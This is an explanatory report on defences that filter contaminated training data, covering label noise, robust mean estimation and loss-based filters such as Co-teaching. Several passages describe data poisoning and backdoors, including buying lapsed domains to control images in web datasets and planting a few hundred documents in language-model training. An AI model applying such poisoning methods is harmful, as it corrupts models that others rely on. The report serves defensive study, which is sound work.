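# Separating clean from contaminated training data: how filtering and denoising defences work, and when they fail

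## What is contaminated training data, and what can a defence do about it?

Machine-learning models learn from examples. In supervised classification, the most common setting, each example pairs an input (a photograph, an email, a file) with a label, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. A training set is contaminated when some of its examples are wrong, anomalous, or planted by someone who wants to change what the model learns. The contamination fraction, written ε, is the share of such examples. (Contamination has a second common meaning, the leaking of test questions into training data, as in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), which is a different problem.)

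Training does not filter out bad examples by itself. A large neural network has enough parameters to fit any labels, even random ones, and fitting wrong labels makes it less accurate on new inputs. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A network trained with 40% of the labels scrambled is much less accurate than one trained on the correct labels, even with all the usual safeguards against overfitting. The defences in this report try to separate likely-clean from likely-contaminated examples before training the final model.

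### Wrong labels, hidden anomalies and planted examples

Label noise means labels that are wrong by accident, as when an annotator in a hurry marks a dog as a cat. Researchers describe such errors with a table of probabilities T, whose entry T(i, j) is the chance that an example of true class i carries the label j. Under symmetric noise, the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. With K classes and a noise rate δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the other classes with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a dog keeps its label 60% of the time and has a 4.4% chance of being labelled a cat, the same as its chance of being labelled a truck. Asymmetric noise falls mostly on similar classes, so a dog is labelled a cat far more often than it is labelled a fish.

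Both models give every dog the same chance of being mislabelled. Under instance-dependent noise, that chance also depends on the particular picture, and harder examples get wrong labels more often. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces this kind of noise by degrading inputs and letting a pool of classifiers label the results. Lowering the contrast in a picture of a dog hides its fur, snout and ears until the silhouette looks like a black cat. Adding specks of noise to a handwritten 5 closes its open curves, so it looks like an 8.

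Training data without labels can also be contaminated. An anomaly detector for a factory learns what the sensor readings look like in normal running and raises an alarm at anything else. If a valve was already sticking while the engineers recorded their "normal" data, the detector learns to treat a sticking valve as normal. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a deliberate version in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Operators retrain such detectors on fresh data because plants change over time, and an attacker who tampers with the readings during retraining can make a later attack look normal.

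A poisoned example is one that an attacker inserted or altered to change what the model learns. NIST sorts poisoning by its aim. General degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse overall, as when a spam filter blocks ordinary mail until people stop using it. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs, such as making a particular malicious file pass as harmless. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an image classifier might work normally except on pictures with a certain small patch, which it assigns to a class the attacker chose. Routine accuracy checks usually expose general degradation but reveal little about targeted errors and backdoors, which hardly change performance on ordinary inputs.

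An attacker can pursue any of these aims with clean-label poisons, whose labels still look correct to a human. Malware classification is well suited to such attacks because outsiders can submit files while antivirus software supplies the labels. Inspection by eye is weak protection against them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators examined the products of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the input but not the label. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label poisons too.

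### How much contamination do real datasets hold?

Label errors are the best-measured kind of contamination. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They estimate that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong. The true rate could be higher because nobody checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag.

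Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in 5.83% of the validation labels in ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That figure is a lower bound. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found about 12% of the labels wrong, with 3.8% of the images showing nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The two teams used different annotation procedures, so errors missed by the first team may not explain the whole gap. Still, Song and colleagues list ImageNet among the clean datasets, with a noise rate of about zero. Experimenters who add artificial noise to a "clean" benchmark may be starting from a higher ε than they think.

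Cheaper labels contain more errors. For *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), annotators checked 212,588 images from the web and found that about 32% had wrong labels. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), crowd workers relabelled the training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, so that researchers could study real human mistakes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses text datasets labelled by automatic rules, where up to half the labels can be wrong.

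| Dataset | Wrong labels | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (test set) | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (test set) | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| IMDB, film reviews (test set) | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| QuickDraw, sketches | 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet-1k (validation set) | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| Food-101N, food photographs | 18.4% | Song and colleagues |
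| WebVision, web images | 20% | Song and colleagues |
| Clothing1M, clothing photographs | 38.5% | Song and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10N, crowd-labelled CIFAR-10 | 9%, 18% or 40.2%, by version | Song and colleagues |
| Yoruba and Hausa text, rule-labelled | 40% and 50% | *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* |

There is no comparable count for planted examples. NIST lists a few documented cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and mislabelled ransomware on the VirusTotal scanning service. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them.

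For large web datasets, researchers have measured how much an attacker could poison, not how much has been poisoned. Many of these datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain name lapses, whoever buys it controls what its addresses return. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated how much of each dataset sat on lapsed domains that anyone could buy. For $60, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M.

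Even such small shares can affect a model. In a simulation on a private copy of LAION-400M, the same team altered 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the set, and the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. Six of the ten datasets they first studied have since adopted checksums, which reveal any file that has changed since the list was made. Checksums also reject files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures.

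So ε can describe very different problems. Label noise ranges from a fraction of a percent to half the data, while planted examples can matter at shares thousands of times smaller. In language-model experiments described later, about 250 planted documents were enough. When ε is large, no method can pass certain limits without further assumptions, as the next section explains.

### Score, split, act, retrain

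Most of the defences in this report share four steps. The defender scores every training example by how suspect it looks, splits the set at a threshold, acts on the suspect examples, and trains the final model on the resulting data.

Confident learning, the algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues used, shows the first two steps. It trains a classifier on part of the data and collects its predictions on the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. Each example's score is the probability the model gives to its label minus the highest probability it gives to any other label. If a photograph is labelled "tiger" and the model gives 10% to tiger and 70% to cheetah, the photograph scores −0.6. The algorithm then estimates how many labels in the whole set are wrong and flags that many examples with the lowest scores. Other filters score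 examples by training loss, by position among the model's internal features, or by similarity to a few examples that someone has checked by hand.

There are four things to do with a suspect example.

- **Remove it.** This works for any kind of contamination. It also throws away clean examples that merely look odd, a failing that Song and colleagues call over-cleaning.
- **Down-weight it.** The defender multiplies its loss by a small number, so that it pulls less on the model. Choosing the weights is awkward, because a good scheme for one dataset and noise type may be a bad one for another.
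- **Relabel it.** The new label is often a blend: α times the given label plus 1 − α times the model's own prediction. With α at 0.3, a picture labelled "cat" that the model reads as a dog becomes 30% cat and 70% dog. Where classes are easy to confuse, the model ends up training on its own mistakes.
- **Keep the input and drop the label.** The example joins a pool of unlabelled data, and the final model trains by semi-supervised learning, which draws on inputs with and without labels.

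Relabelling an example or dropping its label makes sense when the label is wrong. In a clean-label poison, the label is right and the input is harmful, so both actions leave the harmful part in the training set. An example may still do harm without its label, since NIST lists attacks on semi-supervised learning that work entirely through unlabelled data. Removal is therefore the natural choice against planted examples, and its drawbacks become the main concern.

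Some defences work without separating clean from contaminated data. They change the loss function so that no single example has much influence, or they train many models on separate subsets of the data and combine their predictions by voting.

### What a filter catches and what it costs

Three measures describe the filter. Recall is the share of contaminated examples that it catches. Precision is the share of removed examples that were contaminated. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. Two more measures describe the model trained afterwards. The attack success rate is how often the attacker's intended behaviour appears, and clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Usage varies between papers; Han and colleagues, for instance, use "false-positive rate" for the share of removed examples that were clean, which is one minus precision and usually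 far larger than the rate defined above.

Take 100,000 training examples, 1% of them contaminated, and a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Of the 1,000 contaminated examples it catches 950 and leaves 50. Of the 99,000 clean examples it discards 4,950. It has removed 5,900 examples to get rid of 950, so its precision is about 16%. In general, with recall r and false-positive rate f,

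precision = εr / (εr + (1 − ε)f).

The same filter reaches a precision of 93% when ε is 40% but 0.2% when ε is 0.01%, because clean examples outnumber contaminated ones by far more in the second case.

Measured precision partly follows this pattern. Across the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues studied, an average of 51% of the flagged labels that people checked were real errors. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where errors are rarest, the figures were 15% and 20%. But precision was 90% on AudioSet, a collection of sound clips with errors in 1.35% of its labels, so the quality of the score matters as well as the base rate. Recall is unknown for all ten because measuring it requires checking the unflagged examples. This is one reason researchers like artificial noise, where they know exactly which labels they changed.

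In the worked example, the filtered set of 94,100 examples still contains 50 contaminated ones, so ε is about 0.05%. That is almost negligible if they are accidental label noise. It could matter if they are poison, because it is some 200 times the share that was enough in the LAION-400M simulation, though that simulation used a different model and a much larger dataset.

The 4,950 lost clean examples are not a random sample either. Confident learning mistakenly flagged correctly labelled images such as a close crop of an old sewing machine and an aeroplane seen from its own cockpit. A filter that removes unusual but correct examples leaves fewer of the rare cases that a model can learn the most from. Carlini and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that filtering text and images about people may also erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

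A defence that reports only a low attack success rate may therefore have removed many clean examples or reduced the model's accuracy. Recall alone is also inadequate, since deleting the whole training set gives perfect recall. Han and colleagues set three requirements: the attack fails, accuracy stays close to that of a model trained on the original clean data, and the defence removes few examples. Their experiments show why one measure is not enough. In one test, they planted 500 clean-label poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, an ε of 1%, and repeated the attack on 20 poisoned datasets. SAGE, their own filter, compares each image with 22 verified ones. Deep k-NN flags images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours, and EPIC drops images that are isolated from the rest during training. Recall and the false-positive rate in the table are calculated from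 the paper's average counts, using the definitions above.

| Defence | Images removed | Recall | False-positive rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 96% | 0.8% | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 8% | 0.4% | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 12% | 41% | 5% | 87.9% |

Judged only by attack success, SAGE and EPIC are equal, but EPIC discarded two fifths of the dataset. In the same paper's backdoor tests, a defence called FLARE cut attack success to 10% or less, but it also lowered clean accuracy from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

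In the Deep k-NN row, the filter left about 460 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack still failed in 18 of 20 runs. Clean accuracy also fell by almost five points, far more than removing 225 of 50,000 images should cause. Something in the retraining, apart from the removal of poisons, probably weakened both the attack and the model. A control run that drops 225 images at random and retrains in the same way would show how much of the fall in attack success is due to the filter.

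## How much contamination can any method tolerate?

Statisticians have worked on contaminated data since the 1960s, mostly on estimating a mean, which is a simpler task than training a classifier. Their results matter here because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, also uses averages. At each step, it calculates a change to the model's parameters from each example in a batch, then applies the average change. Contaminated examples that shift this average also change the model.

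### Two models of contamination

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed what is still the standard model. A contaminated dataset is a sample from the mixture

P = (1 − ε)D + εQ,

where D is the distribution of clean examples and Q can be anything at all. Whoever chooses Q adds bad examples without looking at the clean ones and cannot delete any. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work mainly with a stronger adversary. This one inspects all n clean examples, deletes any εn of them and puts arbitrary examples in their place.

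A stranger who can only upload files resembles Huber's adversary, while an insider who can edit the dataset resembles the stronger one. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 X-rays in a dataset show a rare fracture. With ε at 5%, the stronger adversary can delete all 50. Under Huber's model, most would remain, mixed with bad examples.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

An example dataset contains ten delivery times in days: 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 24, 500 and 500. The first eight are genuine, including the 24, and their mean is 7. The two entries of 500 are errors, so the contaminated fraction ε is 20%. A trimmed mean drops the same number of values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest.

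| Dropped from each end | Values left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary mean) | all ten | 105.6 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 24, 500 | 69 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| 4 (median) | 5, 5 | 5 |

Dropping two from each end matches the true ε and gives an answer close to 7. Dropping only one leaves a 500 in the list, and if the errors had been 5 million instead, the result would have been over 600,000. Dropping three or more loses the genuine 24-day delivery and makes the answer 2 days too low, however large the errors are. A budget below ε therefore risks unlimited error, while a budget above it adds a limited error, mostly by discarding rare genuine cases.

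The breakdown point is the fraction of contaminated data beyond which an estimator can be made arbitrarily wrong. A single bad value can do this to the mean. A trimmed mean tolerates bad values up to the share it drops from each end, and the median tolerates any share below half.

An estimator still has some error below its breakdown point. Suppose a fraction ε of n examples is contaminated, and the clean data follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The median's error is then on the order of 1/√n + ε, as Kamath (2024) explains in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. More data shrinks the 1/√n term, but no method can remove the ε term. If two bell curves have centres about ε apart, an adversary can add different bad examples to each so that the two mixtures become identical, and even an infinite sample won't show which curve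 was the real one.

### The cost of misjudging ε

Most robust algorithms need an upper bound on ε as an input, and the trimming example shows why this bound is hard to choose. Estimates of ε also change, as when the recheck of ImageNet roughly doubled its estimated error rate. A filter budget based on the earlier figure would have been about half of what was needed.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for handling an unknown ε. The procedure runs the algorithm several times with falling guesses for ε, such as 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Each guess has a known error guarantee, which holds if the guess is at least the true ε. Two guesses that are both high enough give answers near the truth, so those answers can differ by at most the sum of their guarantees. The procedure picks the smallest guess whose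 answer stays within this limit when compared with the answer from every larger guess. With closely spaced guesses, the error is at most about three times the guarantee for the true ε.

The remedy fails if the natural spread of the clean data is also unknown. Suppose 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 21. The true value could always be 0, with a tenth of the data contaminated, or the data could be clean, with a true mean of 2.1. We can't tell which from the values alone. Similarly, in the list of delivery times, we can judge 24 to be genuine and 500 to be an error only because we have some prior idea of how long parcels take.

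Judging an estimate's accuracy is also much harder than making a good estimate. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, studied the shortest interval that reliably contains the true centre of Gaussian data. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) reports their interval length as of order 1/√n + ε when the contamination rate ε is known, and 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) when it isn't. With a million examples and 1% contamination, and ignoring constants, the length is 0.011 standard deviations if the rate is known and about 0.7 if it isn't.

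Not knowing ε makes confidence intervals much longer even when contamination is milder. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) shows this for the case where bad values have shifted centres but the same measurement noise as good ones. A defender may therefore have a nearly optimal estimate but no useful bound on its error.

### Why many dimensions make it harder

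A neural network represents a photograph as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Sorting and trimming work when each data point is a single number, but they do not extend easily to such lists.

Suppose clean examples are points in 10,000 dimensions, and each coordinate varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Squared deviations add up across coordinates, so a typical clean point lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. If 5% of the points are outliers at distance 100, all in the same direction, a rule that discards distant points misses them because they are no further out than typical clean points. Yet they shift the mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5, whereas the sampling error in the mean of a million clean examples would be only about 0.1.

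Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't help. If every outlier has the value 1 in all 10,000 coordinates, each outlier is exactly 100 from the centre, but no single coordinate looks odd. Each median moves by only about 0.066, but across 10,000 coordinates these errors combine to 6.6, which is larger than the mean's error. Diakonikolas and Kane note that this method's error can grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can grow at the same rate.

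The Tukey median, a classical estimator, avoids the problem. It is the point that lies deepest in the data along every possible direction, and its error for Gaussian data stays near ε in any number of dimensions, given enough examples. But computing it is NP-hard, so in practice it soon takes too long as dimensions are added. Kamath writes that until 2016, every known method either took exponential time or had an error that grew with the dimension.

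### The spectral filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) offered a way out, and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) turned it into working code in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. The method relies on the fact that outliers do little harm unless they point in the same direction. In a million examples, 50,000 outliers at distance 100 in random directions would nearly cancel out, shifting the mean by only about 0.02. To shift it by 5, they would all have to point the same way, which stretches the data along that direction.

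The filter works as follows.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary along every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance. In clean data of this kind, the variance is close to 1 in every direction. In the example above, the outliers raise it to about 476 along their own direction.
3. If the largest variance exceeds 1 by no more than about ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
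4. Otherwise, look at each point's position along that direction only. Find a cut-off beyond which there are many more points than a bell curve allows, and remove everything beyond it.
5. Return to step 1 with the remaining points.

In the example, the clean points lie within about 5 of the centre along the suspicious direction and the outliers lie at 100, so one pass removes all the outliers. Removing subtler outliers takes more passes.

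It is safe to stop at step 3 because a share ε of the points can shift the mean by δ only if they lie on average δ/ε away along some direction, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance there. With ε at 5%, a shift of 1 adds 20 to a variance that should be 1, while a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.2. If the variance is close to its expected value in every direction, the mean must be nearly right, even if many outliers remain.

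The filter therefore needs reasonable precision, because each pass must remove more outliers than clean points, but it doesn't need high recall. For Gaussian data and small ε, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that at least two thirds of the points removed in a pass are outliers.

The final error depends on what the defender can assume about the clean data. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction, contaminating a fraction ε of the examples adds an error of the order of ε√(log(1/ε)). If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of the order of σ√ε. If σ is 1 and we ignore constants, 5% contamination gives an error of 0.09 in the Gaussian case and 0.22 in the bounded-variance case, while 1% gives 0.02 and 0.10. These errors don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the number of examples needed does.

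Accuracy is worse under the weaker assumption because it allows genuine rare groups. A clean dataset with a variance of about 1 could have 5% of its points 4.5 standard deviations out on one side, and those points would shift the mean by about 0.22. A filter cannot distinguish them from contamination. No method can beat σ√ε by more than a constant factor under this assumption. In the Gaussian case the known limit is ε, and there is evidence that no fast algorithm can close the small remaining gap to that limit against the stronger adversary.

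The proofs apply only when ε is below some small constant. In many realistic tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the filter removed no outliers because its cut-offs were so cautious. They tuned the cut-off until the filter removed between half and one and a half times the expected share of outliers, which requires a fair guess at ε. They compared methods on artificial data with 10% contamination in 100 to 400 dimensions. The errors of the ordinary mean, simple pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension, while the filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean points alone.

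They also tried a dataset of 1,387 Europeans whose main patterns of genetic variation, plotted in two dimensions, resemble a map of Europe. Added outliers destroyed the map and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four people in the data, so the filter treated them much as heavy trimming treated the 24-day parcel. (A later section covers spectral signatures, which apply a similar test to a network's features to find backdoors.)

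### When most of the data are bad

Suppose half the readings from a set of sensors cluster around 0 and the other half around 1,000, and one of these halves is fake. The data look the same whichever half is fake, so any method gives the same single answer in both cases. In at least one case, that answer is wrong by 500 or more. An adversary could place the fake cluster any distance away, so the error has no limit. When fakes are the majority, an adversary can make the false cluster larger than the true one, and a method that picks the larger cluster will pick the wrong one.

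Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, get round this with list-decodable learning, in which the method returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. If α = 1 − ε is the clean share of the data, the list needs about 1/α answers, because at most 1/α separate groups can each make up a share α of the data. With 90% contamination, for example, at most ten separate groups can each hold a tenth of the points, so the list needs about ten answers.

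Their algorithm starts by giving every data point its own estimate of the answer, while limiting how far the estimates can spread out. It removes points that increase this spread too much, groups the remaining estimates into clusters and returns one candidate per cluster. If the clean data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the best candidate lies within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. At 90% contamination (α = 0.1), that expression is about 5.5σ. This is poor by the standards of the previous section, but small compared with the distance between a typical clean point and the mean, which can be 100σ in 10,000 dimensions.

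A few verified examples can then pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. The learner has a large untrusted dataset, of which only a share α is clean, and a small set known to come from the clean distribution. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified examples, so ten candidates need only a handful.

A longer list can give a more accurate answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) showed in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that, for Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1, a list can include an answer within any chosen distance r of the true mean. If α is the clean fraction of the data, the list has about exp(log²(1/α)/r²) entries, with an unspecified constant in the exponent, and no method can use far fewer. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows extremely fast as r shrinks.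 With 75% contamination and the constant taken as 1, the list needs about 2,200 entries for r = 0.5 and about 10⁸³ for r = 0.1.

The reduction in verified examples is more promising, at least in theory. In 10,000 dimensions, averaging verified examples alone takes about 40,000 of them to reach an accuracy of 0.5. If the untrusted data is used as well, the formula gives about 31, again ignoring constants. But the untrusted dataset must be enormous, because its required size grows exponentially with the length of the list.

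A small audit can also correct the output of an unreliable filter. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) assumes that a classifier has scored how likely each example is to be clean, and that someone has checked a random sample. Suppose the scores imply that 700 of 1,000 examples are clean, but are on average 0.1 too high on the audited examples. The corrected count is then 600. The method applies the same correction to the statistics used to compare two distributions, and its guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated and most of the data are contaminated. A later section compares other ways that practical systems use trusted sets, such as learning a weight for each noisy example, as in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026).

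These guarantees are much weaker for classifiers. Charikar and colleagues point out that for one standard linear classifier, their general bound on the loss is no better than the loss from giving each class a probability of 50%. With trusted examples, a method can provably tolerate more than 50% contamination, but the theory doesn't predict how well a neural network will do.

### Why random label noise can exceed half

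The 50% limit assumes an adversary who can make the bad data look like clean data from a different distribution. More restricted contamination is easier to handle. When bad points have shifted centres but the same Gaussian noise as good ones, the error can be made as small as desired for any ε below half, according to *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025). *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) notes that in linear regression where the contamination affects only the noise term, estimates can still converge on the true values with ε close to 1.

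Random label noise is another restricted case. Suppose there are ten classes and 90% symmetric noise, which under a common convention means that 90% of labels are redrawn at random from all ten classes, including the right one. Then 10% of dog pictures keep their original label and another 9% are redrawn as "dog" by chance, so 19% have the right label. Each of the nine wrong labels appears on only 9%. "Dog" is therefore still the most common label for dog pictures, even though 81% of their labels are wrong.

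If a fraction ρ of labels is redrawn uniformly at random from K classes, then among examples of any one class the right label has an expected share of 1 − ρ + ρ/K, and each wrong label has ρ/K. The right label leads by 1 − ρ, which reaches zero only when every label is random. With ten classes and 98% of labels redrawn, the right label has 11.8% and each wrong one has 9.8%.

This report defines symmetric noise as sending errors only to the *other* classes, which changes the limit. With ten classes, 90% noise gives the right label and each wrong label a 10% share, so no usable signal remains. If errors can also land on the right class, 90% noise still leaves a usable signal. Results from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention.

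A smaller lead also takes more examples to detect. A group of similar pictures needs about 240 members at 90% noise, and about 4,900 at 98%, for the right label to be three standard deviations ahead of a particular wrong one. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so at 98% noise the lead is barely detectable even if a model treats the whole class as one group. Even when the data contain enough information to identify the right label, a training method still has to extract it without fitting the wrong labels too.

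The correct label's lead shrinks much faster when all the errors go to one class than when they are spread across several. If 45% of dogs are labelled "cat" and the rest are labelled correctly, the split is 55 to 45. At 50% the labels tie, and counting them can't show which is right without other evidence of the direction of the errors. Above 50%, the most common label is wrong.

An adversary who can choose which labels to change can mislabel most of a class by changing far less than 50% of the whole dataset. In CIFAR-10, relabelling 2,501 of the 5,000 dogs as cats makes "cat" the majority label among dogs, but changes only about 5% of the training labels. By contrast, when random noise makes 81% of all labels wrong, the correct label is still the most common one in every class.

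### What filtering can gain when errors are random

Recent theory gives a similarly favourable result for selecting clean subsets. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) studies pairs of images and captions in which a share α is correctly matched and the rest have captions from random images. Contrastive learning trains the model to place each image close to its own caption in feature space and far from other captions. The filter trains one model on the contaminated pairs, uses it to score how well each caption fits its image, then trains again on the best-scoring pairs. It needs no trusted examples or outside model.

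Without filtering, the error is proportional to 1/(α√n), and the proof includes a matching lower bound. With filtering, when α is fairly large, the error is at most proportional to 1/√(αn), which is how it would scale for a model trained on the αn clean pairs alone. If a quarter of the pairs are clean, the unfiltered error is four times as large as with fully clean data, and making up for that would take 16 times as many pairs. Filtering reduces these factors to two and four.

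When α is very small, the bound on the filtered error no longer depends on α. This is possible because a mismatched pair still contains a real image and a real caption, so it provides some information about the structure of images and the structure of captions. Experiments on artificial data showed the same two patterns.

The result assumes random errors, linear models and Gaussian noise. Pareek and colleagues modelled mismatches as random because they considered this a better description of captions scraped from the web than an adversary would be. A planted pair whose caption fits its image would score well under this filter, and the theorem does not cover such pairs.

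## How do two-stage filters use training loss to find wrong labels?

When label errors are random, the right label can remain the most common one in its class even if most labels are wrong. A training method can benefit from this only if it learns the common pattern without fitting the exceptions. Most filters for label noise rely on the training loss, which measures how badly a network's prediction matches an example's label. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to that label. The loss is 0.11 if the network gives the label 90% and 3.0 if it gives 5%.

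### Common patterns come first

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that large networks fit random labels perfectly with no change to the training settings. As the share of random labels in CIFAR-10 approached 100%, accuracy on test images fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

Networks fit patterns that many examples share before they fit individual wrong labels, which is called the memorisation effect. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked while the networks still mispredicted many training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest.

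Suppose 1,000 photographs of dogs include 550 labelled "dog" and 50 with each of nine wrong labels. The 550 right labels change the network's parameters in a similar direction, linking fur and snouts to "dog". The 450 wrong labels pull in nine different directions and partly cancel out. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) uses this cancellation to explain why networks learn right labels first. The wrong labels dominate training only after the network has learned the shared pattern and little loss remains on the right labels.

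The later stage of training can greatly reduce accuracy. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reports that an 18-layer network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise reached 79.4% accuracy at its best epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but averaged 57.9% over the last ten epochs. At 80% noise, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 26.1%.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that instead fit wrong labels first when every training step uses the whole dataset. If there are only a few wrong labels, each can then affect the update more than each right one. With small batches, which all the filters below use, the wrong labels differ from one step to the next, and this effect weakens or disappears.

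Fitting wrong labels does not always make a network worse. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted every car label. The result was similar when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars, although half of those labels would be right by chance. This weakens the case for stopping training early, at least at modest noise rates. A filter instead requires the loss on wrong labels to stay high for long enough to identify them.

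That time may be short for real labelling mistakes. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* found that networks memorise human labelling errors more easily than an equal proportion of artificial ones, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous pictures.

### Trimmed loss and Co-teaching

The small-loss criterion treats the examples that a network fits early, with low loss, as clean. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, used it to build a counterpart of the trimmed mean. They seek the fraction α of examples and the model parameters that together minimise the total loss on those examples. This is intractable in general, so their method alternates between selecting the fraction α of examples with the lowest current loss and retraining the model on them.

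For linear models, Shen and Sanghavi proved that each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error due to measurement noise. The proof requires the true clean share to be high enough and α to be below it. In their experiments, neural networks early in training were more accurate on clean examples than on bad ones in several settings, including 40% random label errors, 40% systematic errors and a set containing 250 backdoored images.

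A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it keeps an example with a wrong label, training on that example lowers its loss, which makes it more likely to be kept in the next round. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to prevent this by using two networks that start from different random parameters. Each network ranks the examples in a batch by loss and passes those with the lowest losses to the other network, which trains on them. The two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so one may give a high loss to a wrong label that the other would keep.

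Co-teaching keeps most of the data at first and drops more as the risk of memorisation grows. The share it keeps is

R = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1),

where T is the epoch and τ is the assumed noise rate. With τ at 50% and batches of 128, each network passes on 96 examples at epoch 5 and 64 from epoch 10 onwards.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training ended at 48.9% accuracy. MentorNet, which in this comparison trained one network on its own small-loss choices, reached 71.1%. Co-teaching, in which two networks exchange their small-loss choices, reached 74.0%. The exchange helped far more when 45% of each class's labels were changed to one specific other class. Ordinary training then ended at 49.5%, MentorNet at 58.1% and Co-teaching at 72.6%.

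Co-teaching needs an estimate of the noise rate, and a bad estimate is costly. On MNIST with 50% noise, Han, Yao and colleagues tried several drop rates:

| Share dropped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 75.9% |
| 37.5% | 82.0% |
| 50% (the noise rate) | 91.3% |
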